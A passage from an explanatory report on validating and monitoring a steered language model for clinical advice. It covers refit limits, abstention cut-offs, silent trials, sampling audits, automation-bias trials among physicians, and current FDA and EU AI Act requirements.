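If the system fails and staff study the failures to refit the vector, those cases become fitting data, and the new vector needs a fresh test set. Repeated attempts also make an unsafe system more likely to pass by chance. If it has a 5% chance of passing each time, it has a 14% chance of passing at least once in three attempts, even with a fresh test set for each. The plan should limit the number of refits.

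The cut-off for abstention should depend on how harmful an error is. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *k* points and abstaining earns nothing, the system should answer only when its probability of being right exceeds *k*/(1 + *k*). A penalty of 9 points requires more than 90% confidence, and a penalty of 19 requires more than 95%. This rule works only if the detector's probabilities are accurate in the target field, and probe cut-offs have transferred badly to new fields. The hospital also needs to limit how often the system abstains, because a system that passes half its questions to a pharmacist may save no time.

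### A silent trial, then monitoring

A system that passes tests on stored cases can move to a silent trial, where it answers real questions as they arrive but staff work as usual and never see its answers. Reviewers later compare its answers with what the staff did. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists silent trials, which it calls "shadow deployment", among the kinds of evidence the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is considering for such devices.

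A silent trial uses the real mix of cases, so dangerous ones may be rare. If 6% of messages contain a hazard, as in the Medicaid messages, a clinic must process 5,000 messages to see 300 hazardous ones. The trial also needs a rule for messages in which the system flags an emergency that staff have missed. Someone outside the treating team should check these within minutes, because protecting the experiment doesn't justify leaving a patient in danger.

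After launch, the hospital should keep grading a random sample of answers, because complaints reveal only the errors that somebody noticed. A small sample can take months to reveal a rise in errors. Suppose the harmful rate triples from 1% to 3%, and a pharmacist checks 100 answers a month and raises an alarm if at least four are harmful. The chance of an alarm in any one month is only 35%. Checking 400 answers a month, with the alarm at nine, raises that chance to about 85%. Either scheme gives a false alarm in about 2% of normal months. The share of questions that open the gate or lead to abstention takes no extra work to track, and a sudden change in it may be the first sign that the questions have changed.

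Any change of model, prompt or numerical precision calls for new validation. A new model needs a new vector and the full protocol. For a small change to the prompt or precision, the hospital can run the old and new versions on the same stored cases, have experts grade every answer whose content differs, and apply the non-inferiority test. It should add fresh cases each year because medical advice changes and developers gradually tune their systems to a test set they know well.

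### Why human review is not enough

This validation is still needed when a pharmacist reads each draft, because people tend to accept plausible output from a machine, a habit called automation bias. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a randomised trial that measured this bias among physicians in Pakistan.

The 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary reference sources. The recommendations were unaltered for 22 participants, while the other 22 received a set in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants looked at the recommendations.

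In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, three physicians graded the diagnoses, evidence and proposed next steps without knowing which group each participant was in. The group given unaltered advice scored 84.9%, and the group given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the participants' first-choice diagnoses, it was 18.3 points.

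These averages cover all six cases. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the adjusted loss in those cases was about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done better alone. It was also small, and real systems seldom give bad advice in half of all cases. Rarer errors could be harder to catch, because a reviewer who has read fifty good answers in a row may stop checking closely.

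Less careful review can cancel the benefit of steering. Suppose an unsteered model gives harmful answers 4% of the time and the reviewing pharmacist catches 80% of them, so 0.8% of all answers are harmful and get through. If steering halves the harmful answers to 2%, but the pharmacist relaxes and catches only 60% of them, 0.8% still get through. The final test should therefore use planted errors to measure how the pharmacist and the system perform together, rather than assessing only the model's drafts.

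Warnings can help reviewers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a second trial, in which 72 physicians worked with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each case showing the average accuracy rating from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). A probe inside a steered model could drive a similar light with almost no extra computation, but it would miss some errors, and a green light on a wrong answer might make the physician even less careful.

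### What US rules require

Device law in the United States is binding, but FDA guidance describes the agency's current thinking and creates no legally enforceable duties, according to Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*. Manufacturers usually follow the guidance anyway because the FDA decides whether they may sell the device.

The FDA's most relevant document, on the life cycle of AI-enabled devices and applications to market them, has been a draft since January 2025. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency has made finalising it a priority for the 2027 fiscal year, along with drafting guidance on generative AI. In August 2026 the agency issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on risk assessment, testing before sale and monitoring afterwards (FDA,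 2026). The paper, which does not commit the agency to anything, proposes a large benchmark test followed by confirmation under clinical conditions, much like the sequence above.

Separate FDA guidance, final since December 2024, covers planned changes. A manufacturer can submit a plan that describes future modifications, how it will test them and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A plan could in principle include refitting a steering vector on new cases, with a fixed test and pass mark. Swapping in a different underlying model would be much harder to specify in advance.

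To fall outside device law, software for health professionals must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with ordinary medical information, support a professional's decision, and let the professional review the basis for its recommendation. Mondaq's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* gives the example of software that suggests a specific antibiotic from a patient's history. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules on this software if that antibiotic is the only clinically appropriate option, but the policy does not cover software that also analyses laboratory spectra to diagnose the infection.

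By these criteria, a steered model that reads X-rays would be a medical device. The pharmacists' tool might be exempt from regulation if it shows its sources, although a vector that shifts the answer provides no reasoning for the pharmacist to check. A chatbot for patients would not qualify, because the exemption covers only advice to professionals. A triage tool would probably be regulated because triage decisions are urgent.

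The FDA revised these criteria in January 2026, removing automation bias and time pressure from its test of whether software merely supports a decision, according to Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026). Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?* (2026) reports that the FDA still considers time pressure when it asks whether a professional can independently review the recommendation, because hurried clinicians are more likely to over-rely on software. The Qazi trial suggests that physicians can over-rely on software even when they have more than ten minutes for each case.

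RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb argues Congress should write separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. These rules would fall between full device regulation and no regulation.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act binds anyone who puts an AI system on the EU market or into service there, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Its main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

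The new dates depend on the use. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as credit assessment, pricing of life and health insurance, and the administration of justice. The Act's list of these uses also includes emergency patient triage. For medical devices and other regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. These dates are fixed, even though only one of the planned standards, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

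From then on, providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and logs, and design for human oversight and adequate accuracy. The Act requires that overseers be able to guard against automation bias, but it sets no maximum error rate. For medical devices, some of these duties may not apply where device law already gives equal protection. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that the European Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027.

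Basu and colleagues argue that such rules assume people can correct a model's errors once they understand its internals. They infer a lot from the Act, because human oversight can mean ignoring the model's answer or switching the system off, and neither requires steering to work.

Many specialist uses fall outside the high-risk group. The justice category covers tools for courts, so it would not normally include a private firm's research assistant. A model that summarises company filings for an investor would not normally be high-risk either, but credit scoring is, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. Some duties still apply to lower-risk systems. Since August 2026, users must know when they are dealing with an AI system, and organisations must support their staff's understanding of AI. The physicians in Qazi's trial had 20 hours of training in AI and still followed bad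 advice.

If a high-risk system is already in use when the duties begin, they apply to it only if its design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities have separate terms. It is unclear whether a new steering vector counts as a significant change. A hospital that substantially modifies a supplier's high-risk system can also become its legal provider and take on the provider's duties. The supplier must then share technical documentation and known weaknesses, which could help the hospital validate the vector.

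| Rule or document | Status in late 2026 | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| US device law | In force | Yes |
| FDA guidance on decision-support software | Final, revised January 2026 | No |
| FDA guidance on planned changes | Final | No |
| FDA guidance on the life cycle of AI devices | Draft | No |
| FDA paper on generative AI devices | Open for discussion | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, from those dates |
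| TRIPOD+AI and TRIPOD-LLM | Published checklists | No |

### Reporting the results

TRIPOD+AI, from 2024, is a 27-item checklist for studies of medical prediction models. TRIPOD-LLM, from 2025, adapts it to language models and covers topics such as prompts and the assessment of generated text. Journals may require them, but neither is legally binding. They list what a study should report but set no minimum standard for its results.

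Neither checklist covers steering. A hospital should also report the steering layer and strength, the source of the fitting cases, the number of settings it tried, and the corrections and damage for each group of patients. Basu and colleagues followed TRIPOD+AI and also reported the unsteered model's score under a second keyword list. Readers could not have spotted the scoring problem without that second score.
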